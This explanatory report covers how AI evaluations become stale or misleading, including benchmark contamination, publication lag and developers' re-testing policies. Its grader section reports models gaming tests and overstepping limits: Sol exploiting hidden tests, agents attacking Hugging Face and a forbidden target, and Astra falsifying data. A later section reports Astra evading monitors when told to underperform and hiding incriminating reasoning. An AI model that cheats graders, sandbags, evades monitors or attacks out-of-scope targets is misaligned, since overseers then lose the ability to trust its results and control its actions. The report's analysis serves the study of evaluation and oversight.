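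OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recite. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix from its ID number alone. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so nobody can correct their scores for this. A model may also have learned from a solution it can't recite.

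The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, but models can also look up answers instead of remembering them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' own history. The coding company Cursor built an agent to read the transcripts of such runs. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

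If both figures are right, the model retrieved fixes for tasks worth about 55 points but lost only 14 points when it couldn't, so it could pass most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Transcripts show that a model looked something up, but testing whether it needed to requires a second run with the access removed. The model can still recall fixes it has memorized during that run, so 73.0% may still be too high.

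Testers can look for memorisation by comparing a model's results on public and private questions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 100% success rate on one of them, compared with 0% for its predecessor.

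The gap between Opus 4.6's results on the public and private tasks looks like contamination, though Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of task in other tests, and METR suspects the gap only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The comparison is ambiguous because the public and private tasks differ in kind. A gap would be much easier to interpret if testers wrote a single pool of questions and chose at random which to publish. Private questions also become less private each time they are used to test a closed model, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers.

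OpenAI applies the same idea to safety. Half the prompts in Astra's jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But OpenAI notes that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates Astra's improvement over those models. For example, two equally safe models might each respond unsafely to 10% of prompts, with their failures independent of each other. On a test made entirely of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%.

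### When the model goes after the grader

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unusable result because the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, although the model, the tasks and the statistics were all in order. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 11.3-hour estimate alone has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

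Counting Sol's cheating attempts as failures measures what it achieved without cheating, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried to do so legitimately. Excluding the attempts avoids that problem but leaves METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, because Sol cheated on them. Counting the attempts as successes mostly measures how weak the environment was. All three rules depend on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected exploit counts as a success under each of them.

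METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own test. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

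In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR later found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. In response, OpenAI ran a new test with a second, forbidden target planted next to some extremely hard hacking tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets are limited evidence about how Astra treats other boundaries.

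### When the model recognises the test

According to OpenAI, a test result may not reflect a model's ordinary behaviour if the model reasons that it is being tested, just as it may not if the model saw the test during training. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

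OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks on which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that the awareness Astra put in writing didn't cause the improvement. OpenAI also had a judge model try to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. The judge wrongly picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulations were perfect.

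Apollo Research found much more awareness in its own scenarios, which are designed to tempt a model into deception. At the second-highest effort setting, Astra showed it in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra showed it in 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

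If Astra wrote that it was being tested in half of its runs and falsified nothing in those, its falsification rate in the other half would be 0.34%, double the overall 0.17% but still far below Sol's 36%. The test awareness that Apollo could see is therefore too rare to hide a large problem. The results would mislead only if Astra often recognised tests without writing it down, which nobody can measure by reading transcripts.

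Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the attacks would be weaker evidence of danger. But AISI says models from other companies have called a real environment simulated and then acted out of bounds, and it is running further experiments.

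OpenAI tries to separate these cases by having another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read Astra's reasoning. The monitor looks for "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its beliefs about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor's judgement doesn't establish causation. A model may mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

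Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, it could evade monitors built to detect this. METR found Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released ten weeks later, misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor.

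## Studies of the delay between testing and publication

The results of a sound test can still mislead people who read them a year later, when better models are available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic papers fall behind the available models. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for papers published from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that mentioned language models or well-known examples such as GPT and Claude. Of the 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as answering medical questions or writing code, and reported a numerical result. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted and read the papers, and two people checked a sample of its work.

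They compared models using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. For each paper, they subtracted the index value of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. For example, a paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) would have a gap of 7.9 points. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose models had an index value.

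The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. The models in papers improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available models, which gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common model in the 2024 papers, and it was probably still close to the best available model at the time of most of those tests. Because the gap fell and then rose, a linear trend is a poor guide to next year's gap.

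### Why the gap is smaller when papers give a test date

Only 18.4% of the full texts say when the tests took place. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. About 94% of the papers behind the 10.45 figure have an assumed date, and the result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap, in index points | Growth per year |
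|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

An earlier test date makes the gap smaller because the best model available then was weaker. The top row shows roughly the gap between the tested model and the best one available when the paper was published, which is what matters to a reader.

For the 746 papers that state a test date and have a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That is close to the bottom row, so tests may typically happen about a year before publication, in which case the main figure is much too high. But the 746 papers also differ from the rest. In the full texts, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and gaps in 2024 were small. Researchers who record the date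 may also choose their models more carefully. These explanations could be separated by applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers instead of using their stated dates. The assumption would be responsible for the difference if the median rose to about 10, and the selection of papers would be if it stayed near 3.5.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model is named only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check 189 of these against a fuller description in the text. The assumption overstated the gap in 119 cases, was about right in 70, and never understated it. If "ChatGPT" always meant the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, the overall median would drop to 2.21. That assumption is too generous, since many authors who name their model had used an older one. An intermediate approach,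 guessing the version from the date, gives a median of 9.01.

The gap stays above zero under all of these assumptions, so it is safe to say that most papers test models behind the best available. The size of the gap is much less certain, and even a one-day difference in a release date can affect the estimate. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family had come out within 90 days of the one tested, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the dates used for those two models are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

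### What the gap means for a paper's conclusions

A large gap doesn't show that a paper is wrong, or that a newer model would have given a different result. Performance on some tasks hardly changes from one model to the next, and a general index is a poor measure of skill in a narrow field. Cost, access and slow peer review are all plausible reasons why researchers used older models, but the study can't separate them. Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether weaker models were more common in papers with negative findings and found no significant difference.

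The gap matters most when authors generalise beyond the models they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models studied. DeepSeek flagged only about 42%, but the researchers corrected this figure upwards because human labels showed that it had missed roughly a quarter of such claims. The estimate also depends on the human coder's judgement, since one coder's labels give 50.2% and the other's give 58.6%. The odds of an abstract generalising this way rose by about 23% a year.

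Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The experiment may have been sound, but a doctor who reads only the headline doesn't learn which model failed or how the researchers had set it up. Reading the whole paper might not help much either, because only 21.2% of full texts on models that can reason before answering state whether reasoning was switched on.

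The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* uses index values from April, so it leaves out GPT-5.5 and all later models, including GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't affect the gaps it reports for earlier papers, but the study can't show how far papers from autumn 2026 lag behind the newest models.

### A model's age and a claim's currency

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) selected 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated the age of the newest named model in each at publication, in days rather than index points. The median age was 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The remaining study, a laboratory's own report, used a model that was 49 days old.

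These figures include any time between a model's release and its test, so they don't measure publication delay alone. One journal article appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was about 287 days old by then. The evidence in preprints can also be old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family had a newer public version by publication. Only three studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor, and a fourth added a newer model late without presenting it as an update. Only seven studies named a model precisely enough to identify the version tested.

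The sample is small, and Iacono selected it for variety, so its percentages don't describe the field as a whole. He had no fixed search terms, found candidate studies with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and had no second person check his coding. Every study included an OpenAI model. The model ages are approximate. For a name like GPT-4o, which can cover several versions, he counted from the family's first release, which may make the model look older than it was. He also used the newest model in each study, which understates the age if most of the work relied on an older one.

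The more useful part of the paper is a distinction between a model's age and a claim's currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed. A study has one publication date, but its conclusions may go out of date at different speeds. Iacono sorts them into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Examples | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, what AI can or can't do | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of harness |
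| Behaviour of a product in use | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | Quickly, when the product or its policies change |
| Patterns and causes of errors | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | Varies; a pattern may persist after the score has changed |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, how people organise work | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

Iacono offers this as a proposal, and nobody has tested whether different reviewers would sort claims the same way. The first row also groups findings that a model can do something with findings that it can't, although the second kind usually goes out of date sooner. The last row needs caution too, because a finding about trust could change with the error rate. Students might reasonably trust a tutor that makes one mistake in fifty more than one that makes one in five.

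### A biology trial that took six months to appear

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from DNA. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with the models (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

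One conclusion of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is that beginners with the models of that time did not complete the work significantly more often. This will stay true because it is limited to a particular period, which the title includes.

A broader conclusion, that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, was out of date before the trial was published. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, while the trial was still running, and developers have released many stronger models since. The trial is therefore no longer good evidence about current models, though the conclusion may still be true, because better answers may not make up for a beginner's lack of practice. The trial was also never strong evidence that AI gave no help, because a comparison between four people and five can't rule out a fairly large benefit.

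The trial also suggests that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into success in the lab. This finding should stay valid longer because it concerns the difference between answering questions and doing physical work. But it could weaken if models get better at guiding people through practical steps, or if people get better at using the models.

Trials like this are probably the most informative evidence about whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work, but they are slow. A developer can repeat written questions on a new model within days, while a laboratory trial needs new volunteers, equipment and weeks of supervision. Repeating the full trial for every release is unrealistic, but researchers could repeat the task on which the two groups differed most, using a current model, to check whether the old result is still a reasonable guide.

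### When developers and institutes publish

Developers don't have to wait for a journal, so they can publish test results on the day they release a model, as OpenAI did for o3 in April 2025 and Anthropic did for Claude 4 in May. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Measuring such a delay requires finding the first edition, because later versions can carry later dates. A later version of the Gemini report is dated 27 June, which would give a delay of about three months.

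Other reports have been late since then. OpenAI took 24 days to document its October 2025 update to GPT-5. Iacono notes that when Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, was announced in July 2026, its technical report had not yet been published. A late report may still describe the released model accurately, but people have to decide whether and how to use the model before they can see the results, unless a law sets an earlier deadline. A report can also be on time but describe an older version of the model, as the o1 card did for dangerous capabilities.

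Public institutes have also published late. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release in December 2024, but their joint report came out 13 days after the release, when developers already had a newer version. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the model reached ChatGPT, but OpenAI had to approve the post first. Outside testers with access to an unreleased model can't always choose when to publish.

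Results published quickly can also predate the best version of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on questions about virology laboratory work, using a version in which models choose a single answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which models must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first result was prompt and accurate, but it didn't show this difference between the models.

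### Checklists for dating a result

Several groups have proposed checklists that would make the age of a result easier to see. VERSIO-AI, by Gringras and Salahshoor, has 13 items for academic papers. They suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to describe the best available models or only a particular class of them, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

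The checklist includes the test date, but not among those three items. This seems a mistake, since missing dates caused most of the uncertainty in Gringras and Salahshoor's own study. An exact version name shows which model a study used, but not when it was tested or which other models were available then. A separate specification for the same checklist makes both the date and the version compulsory, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two.

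More authors could evidently report the date on which they queried the model. *Frontier Lag* cites a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 50.9% of which included it. Leading journals may attract more careful authors, so this doesn't prove that a checklist would raise the rate elsewhere.

Reed and colleagues applied McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met more than two-thirds of the criteria at least partly, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. McCaslin, who led the work on STREAM,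 also worked on the assessments, but the companies had a chance to dispute them. All three reports came out before the standard, so the developers weren't ignoring it.

STREAM's summary checklist doesn't include the date of each test. It does include developers' predictions of how well models will perform in the near future, which could help later readers. If developers predicted that the next model would match human experts within six months, someone reading the report nine months later would know not to rely on the old score.

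Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, use software to gather published results and show readers what is missing, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The cards have a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, has been retired or has been replaced by a newer version. This would warn readers about old results, but when the team analysed its collection, the field was filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks. The software can't extract this information and relies on developers to provide it, so an empty field at launch isn't surprising.

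Iacono proposes that authors should record the dates and settings of their tests and, when a journal accepts the paper, add a short note on what developers have released since. If an important conclusion might have changed, they should rerun a small set of cases on a newer model and publish the results as a dated supplement, leaving the original analysis unchanged.

| Proposal | Who does the work | Test date | Changes after the test |
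|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Authors of academic papers | Listed, but not one of the three essential items | Not covered |
| STREAM | Developers testing for chemical and biological danger | Not in the summary checklist | Predictions of near-term performance |
| Evaluation Cards | Software, using published results | Not among the settings checked for repeatability | A status field, not yet filled in |
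| Iacono's practices | Authors | Required | A note at acceptance, a small retest and a date or event for the next review |

A small retest works best for checking claims that AI can't do something. If the old model failed all 20 of the hardest cases and a new model solves eight, the claim no longer holds. A retest of 20 cases would probably miss rare failures, so it is a poor way to check for them.

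## When developers re-test

Most large AI developers have set out in advance when they will repeat old tests on a new model, in safety policies that they began publishing in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, nine of which have rules on when or how often to run evaluations. The table covers five leading developers. Its last three rows describe the policy versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

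| Developer and policy | What calls for new work | Does time alone? | Does internal use count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | A public model significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Yes, a Risk Report every 3–6 months | Yes, an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
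| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards report doesn't address | No, though a separate framework adds a six-monthly check | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The first external release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | No fixed interval | The rule refers to external release | Google DeepMind's own assessment |
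| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A new frontier model: tests on a first checkpoint, and more if it performs well enough | No fixed interval | Yes, since a critical result stops development | Meta's own assessment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No rule on timing, only limits that a system must meet for deployment | No | The limits refer to deployment | xAI's own assessment |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a new analysis of risk, but not necessarily new tests. Each Risk Report must include evaluation results for every public model and for the riskiest internal ones. The policy doesn't limit how old those results may be, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report comes six months later, that description may be seven months old by then.

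Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers already create. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar.

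OpenAI's policy is the most explicit of the five about changes to a model's surroundings. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, as well as incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

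Google DeepMind no longer has to reassess a model once it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. This saves work, but customers often keep using the older model, and someone may later find a new way to misuse it.

xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Without a rule on timing, it's unclear whether xAI would measure these rates again after an update.

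### Rules that depend on a model being more capable

Most of these rules depend on a judgement that a model has become more capable, and a developer needs tests to make that judgement. Google DeepMind uses automated benchmarks, which it may run at the end of a training run or on several release candidates. So the results of quick tests often determine whether a developer runs a thorough evaluation.

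A rule about capability can also miss a change in behaviour, such as GPT-4.1's loss of alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Whether a developer re-tests also depends on which earlier model it uses for comparison. Suppose a policy requires full tests after a fourfold gain in ability, and a developer releases five updates that each double it. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, it never runs the full tests, although the fifth update is 32 times as able as the original. If it compares each update with the last fully tested model, it runs them at the second update. Anthropic's previous policy compared new models with the last fully tested one. Its current policy compares them with all the models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, including in a system card, so even a brief analysis in one card might raise the threshold for re-testing the next model.

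In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. Under this policy, the company decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It won't update the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules. Between these checks, a serious incident or a riskier use of the model can also require an update, even if the model is no more capable. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases a new version.

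### Effective compute and the older numerical rules

Earlier policies used numerical thresholds to decide when to re-test. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A revision in October 2024 extended the three months to six. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

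Effective compute combines the amount of calculation used in training with the efficiency of the training method:

effective compute = computing used × gain in efficiency

If a developer uses the same amount of computing as last year but its methods are now twice as efficient, effective compute has doubled. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, and a sixfold increase takes nearly ten months. The time limits would therefore have triggered new tests before the compute limits did.

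The time limits existed because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its main training run. According to the old policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter period had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough and improving their methods. In the same revision, it dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support such a precise figure. Its February 2026 rewrite replaced the fourfold and six-month rules with Risk Reports and the phrase "significantly more capable". Google DeepMind's current wording reflects its view that a material change in capability may undermine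 the reasons for accepting a model's risks.

The new wording can cover gains that are not reflected in a compute figure, such as those from a better harness. But it is much harder to enforce, because reasonable people could disagree about what "significantly" means. An auditor with the right records could check whether effective compute had grown fourfold. The South Korean company Naver still had a numerical rule in December 2025. It aimed to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold.

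### How long a safety margin lasts

A result well below a threshold can apply to later models for a time. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This safety margin would be fourfold if, for example, the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours and the best model had a horizon of 10 hours.

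If ability doubles at a steady rate, then after time t

ability = ability at the test × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

The model reaches the threshold when its ability has grown by a factor equal to the margin, so 2^(t ÷ doubling time) = margin. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

time = doubling time × log₂(margin)

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts twice the doubling time. In January 2026, before it corrected its software in March, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for time horizons since 2024. AISI and Anthropic have since given figures of about four months.

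| Margin at the test | Lasts, if ability doubles every 4 months | Lasts, if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| Fourfold | 8 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixfold | 10.3 months | 7.6 months |
| Eightfold | 12 months | 8.8 months |

The formula also gives the margin a schedule requires, which is 2^(interval / doubling time). If nothing prompted an earlier analysis, a seven-month-old description in a Risk Report would need a margin of about 3.4 at the slower rate and just over 5 at the faster one.

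These figures depend on several assumptions, and most of the likely errors would make the real safe period shorter. The formula needs a scale where each doubling means the same thing, which is roughly true of time horizons but not of percentages. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on a protein test with a threshold of 30%. The threshold is nearly four times the score, but it isn't necessarily two doublings away, because scores can stay near zero for several model generations and then rise quickly once a model masters one missing step.

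The test also has to bring out most of what the model can do. With AISI's larger token cap, the best models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks was about seven times as long. That is 2.8 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the slower rate, so a fourfold margin measured under the lower cap would not have existed even on the day of the test. OpenAI sensibly treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which means that a margin calculated from that result is an upper bound on the real one.

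Measurement error also affects how long a margin lasts. METR's confidence intervals are often wide enough that a model could be twice as capable as estimated. If it is, its apparent fourfold margin is only twofold and lasts four months instead of eight. An error of that size always shortens the margin's duration by one doubling time, so it matters most when the margin is small.

Progress also comes in steps, so a developer that releases one large model every eight months might use up a fourfold margin in a day. It should therefore test a large new model even if the formula suggests there is time left. The calculation should start from the most capable model inside the company, which may be well ahead of the public one. The developer must also finish the next tests and install any new safeguards before the margin runs out. If testing takes one month and installing safeguards takes two, an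 eight-month margin leaves five months before the next round has to begin.

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that OpenAI's further development over about the next six months was unlikely to create catastrophic risks from AI improving itself or from models copying themselves and operating independently. This judgment depended on progress staying on trend. It is more useful to a later reader than an undated finding of low risk because it gives a date and a condition for looking again. The Frontier Governance Framework sets no such date, but it requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop holding.

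By June 2026, METR's measurements of the strongest model were no longer reliable enough to check whether progress was still on trend. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling, which is longer than any margin in the table would last.

### How long the tests take

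The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which take very different amounts of time. A developer can compare a new model with one it has already assessed, mostly by running automated benchmarks, and finish within days. Testing whether a model removes a particular bottleneck for an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if testers find something worrying. The most demanding kind simulates a large part of an attack, as in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran for about two months before anyone could analyse the results.

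Outside testers often have to fit their work into the days before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. A language model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers don't disclose how long outside testing took, so these cases may not be typical.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Source of the figure |
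|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
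| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | OpenAI's system card |

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. METR came closest to having that much time with GPT-5, when it received its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before release.

A tester with too little time may reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release and a second checkpoint two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It also had three days with GPT-6 Astra and reached no firm conclusion about that model's alignment.

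Frequent updates make the problem worse. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna again 16 business days after publishing the model's card on 7 October. If an outside group had started a 20-day assessment when the card came out, the model would have changed before the assessment was finished.

Giving testers longer-term access might help more than waiting longer before each release, because testers who already know a company's systems can start work sooner when a new checkpoint arrives. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deeper access to its models and internal systems. Apollo will study selected models, including some that OpenAI hasn't released, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI still chooses the testers, and the first agreements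 cover specific projects, not every update.

### The case for repeating only some tests

Developers have good reasons not to repeat every test. The Frontier Model Forum describes attack simulations as extremely resource-intensive and possibly not informative for every model. It suggests running them periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then applying the findings to representative models. For a small update, a comparison with the previous model may be enough. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing supports this view, because repeating an old test takes time that could be used to build a better one.

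The argument depends on the quick tests still being able to detect a change. OpenAI's hacking puzzles could hardly do this once GPT-5.6 Sol had solved nearly all of them. The Forum recommends replacing benchmarks when they stop distinguishing between models. It also warns that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate testing even if a model's benchmark scores are low. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more tests, because the set-up may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

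An alignment test rerun unchanged on a newer model may not measure the same thing. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company uses regression tests to track known problems across versions, but a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing versions even though their failure rates didn't match those in real use.

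A developer could test its quick check by occasionally running the full set of tests on an update that the quick check had passed. If the full tests kept finding nothing new, the developer would have decent evidence for relying on the quick check. Without such trials, it can't know how many changes the quick check misses.

### Alignment tests before internal use

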